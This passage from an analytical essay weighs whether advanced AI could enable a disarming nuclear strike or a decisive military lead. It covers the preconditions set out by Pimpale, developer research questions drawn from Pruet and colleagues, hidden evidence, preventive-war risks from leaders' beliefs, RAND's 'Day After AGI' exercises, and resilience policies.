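Among proponents, Pimpale gives the most detailed account of what must be true for their case to hold, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*. In his account, AI must make large projects in space much cheaper and speed up military research. The leading state must also be far enough ahead. Once it is, Pimpale thinks it would take two to five years to prepare a disarming strike, and a smaller lead would make this harder. Evidence that launch and satellite costs had barely fallen despite heavy use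 of AI would therefore damage his case, even if AI kept improving at everything else.

The strike he considers most feasible would also come without warning in peacetime, when most mobile launchers are in their garrisons and only a few missile submarines are at sea. Anyone can partly check whether that remains true by using satellite photographs of garrisons and ports. If Russia and China began keeping half their launchers and submarines on patrol, the strike would be much harder to carry out.

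### Questions for AI developers

In OpenAI's paper on international security, Pruet and colleagues list twelve technical uncertainties that AI developers could help resolve. They group these under deterrence, national resources and understanding of rivals, and connect the first two groups to the possibility of a decisive advantage. The uncertainties also fit the five links.

| Link | Open questions |
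|---|---|
| Research | When and how will AI speed up militarily important science? How much computing and research does each major capability need? Can AI make important discoveries in a data center with little visible from outside? |
| Fielding | How far will AI reduce the resources needed for cyber, chemical, biological and other threats? |
| Nuclear forces | Can AI infer secrets from information that nobody protects? How well can it use data from many sources when a rival is trying to deceive it and time is short? |
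| The lead | Will computing power become a decisive national resource? How much will the computing available for running AI affect growth and military advantage? How will the cost of training and running the best models change? |
| Use | What would let AI surpass people at strategy and negotiation? How far will it shorten decisions in complex operations? How well can it predict and influence behavior? |

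The twelve questions don't cover how fast factories can build weapons or how fast a threatened state can adapt. AI companies are badly placed to answer those questions, so even complete answers to the twelve would leave much of the dispute unresolved.

Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its rival's computing power could make discoveries at a decisively faster pace. A company could start to answer that by giving identical AI research teams different amounts of computing power and comparing what they achieve. They also propose tracking how much AI output of a given quality each country can sustain, and how long a government would need to redirect the country's computing power in an emergency, because a country with many chips might still need months to put them to military use.

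They add that AI has tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together. If military skills followed the same pattern, the country that passed one threshold first would probably pass many others first too. If AI remained "spiky", with extraordinary ability in a few areas such as hacking, success in one area would be much weaker evidence of success in others.

### Secret and late evidence

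Governments hide most of the observations that would best show which side is right. Suppose only one in ten successful tracking exercises became public. A publicized success would still triple the proponent's odds, but silence would lower the proponent's 60 percent only to 59, rather than to the 43 it would reach if every success were made public. The public record can therefore look reassuring for years and still be poor evidence that submarines are safe.

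Discoveries that need no hardware are even easier to hide. Pruet and colleagues recall that Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, years before anyone described it publicly. The lack of a public description during those years did not show that the method did not exist.

Evidence can also come too late to act on. If Pimpale is right that a leading state could prepare a strike within two to five years of gaining a sufficient lead, a rival that waited for proof would have time only for quick measures such as decoys and dispersal. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that progress has always been slow enough for rivals to protect their nuclear forces in time, and predicts that AI will change this. Skeptics can accept the history and doubt the prediction, but they may have to decide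 what to build before they know whether the prediction is wrong.

Uncertainty can become an excuse for delay. Pruet and colleagues warn of "a period of false stability", in which costly preparation looks premature because scientists cannot say whether AI will upset existing defenses. They note that much of the argument about timing is now between two years and ten, both short compared with the time security institutions take to change. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* adds that policymakers could foresee many of the trends behind past shocks but mostly failed to plan for their most challenging forms.

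### Belief as a cause of war

Governments will act on what they believe, whether or not the evidence supports it. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than how fast it is actually approaching. He thinks the most likely way for the race to cause a war is a preventive attack, in which a state tries to stop a rival's progress before it is too late. Leaders would have to want to use force and also judge the likely results worth the risk.

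A government's estimate of the risk of domination could determine whether it attacks, even if the technology stays the same. Suppose a preventive attack would remove that risk, and its expected harm would be one-tenth that of losing independence. Attacking would then make sense only if the risk exceeded 10 percent, so a government that believed the proponent's 19 percent would attack, while one that believed the takeoff skeptic's 7 percent would wait.

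Mueller compares a China that expected to lose the race decisively with Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. But he says China might not attack if it expected to copy American advances and put them to better use, or if it doubted that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. He advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military power of AGI while its rival feels insecure. He admits that the U.S. government has little control over this, because companies and individuals have strong incentives to exaggerate to attract investment.

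Mueller's argument implies that the best evidence is dangerous to publish. If the U.S. Navy announced that it could follow every Chinese missile submarine, skeptics would have to reconsider, but so would Beijing, perhaps during a crisis. In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is uncertainty before AGI arrives, and that a faster, more transparent race could give rivals a shared understanding of the risks. Transparency would help if the facts were reassuring, but it could lead to an earlier attack if they showed that one side's deterrent was about to fail.

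RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises provide some evidence of how these beliefs affect advice. In the exercises, people playing senior officials respond to an imaginary crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of one scenario. The players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then said it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked the government for support.

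Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Views of that advantage also affected how seriously participants considered steps that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried most about safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether the advantage would last, a question this dispute has not settled.

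The exercises don't prove that belief in a first-mover advantage caused the aggressive advice. Nobody assigned beliefs at random, and people who already favored a hard line on China may have been more inclined to believe in the advantage. According to Girven, RAND ran 52 sessions of about two hours each across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 13 people a session, or perhaps 80 across the six runs. Girven describes the aim as preparation rather than prediction. A president with weeks to decide and real cities at stake might also be more cautious than someone playing an official for two hours.

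### Policies that hold up under either view

Because decisive evidence may be secret or late, some analysts look for measures that both sides could support now. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to ride out the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it. They would make the country's AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it achieved less, and develop ways to counter a rival's fast-changing AI weapons. They draw on the changes that stabilized the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union.

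Whether both sides should support such a measure depends on its cost. Suppose it would halve a loss of 200 units, saving 100. If it cost 1 unit, it would be worth buying if the chance of the loss were above 1 percent, so even the nuclear skeptic, whose estimate is 1.6 percent, should support it. If it cost 5 units, the chance would have to exceed 5 percent, so the takeoff skeptic and the proponent should still support it, but the nuclear skeptic should not. This calculation leaves out the risk of a war started by mistaken beliefs, which gives skeptics another reason to want resilience.

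Resilience does favor one side in some disputes, however, because hardened data centers would weaken the threat of sabotage on which Hendrycks and colleagues rely. Delaney notes that people who favor mutual threats of sabotage should want data centers in remote places and security loose enough for rivals to see inside, while those who want the United States to race should want the opposite. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy would therefore face objections from people who accept that AGI could be militarily decisive but want the threat of sabotage to prevent a race.

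Other measures avoid that conflict. Delaney recommends research on verifying limits on AI, which would leave governments free to agree on a pause later. Lalwani recommends bringing AI experts into nuclear policy, keeping communication with rivals open, and searching nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit. A state that repairs its own command network does not make its rival's weapons easier to destroy, and the repairs would also protect it against human hackers.
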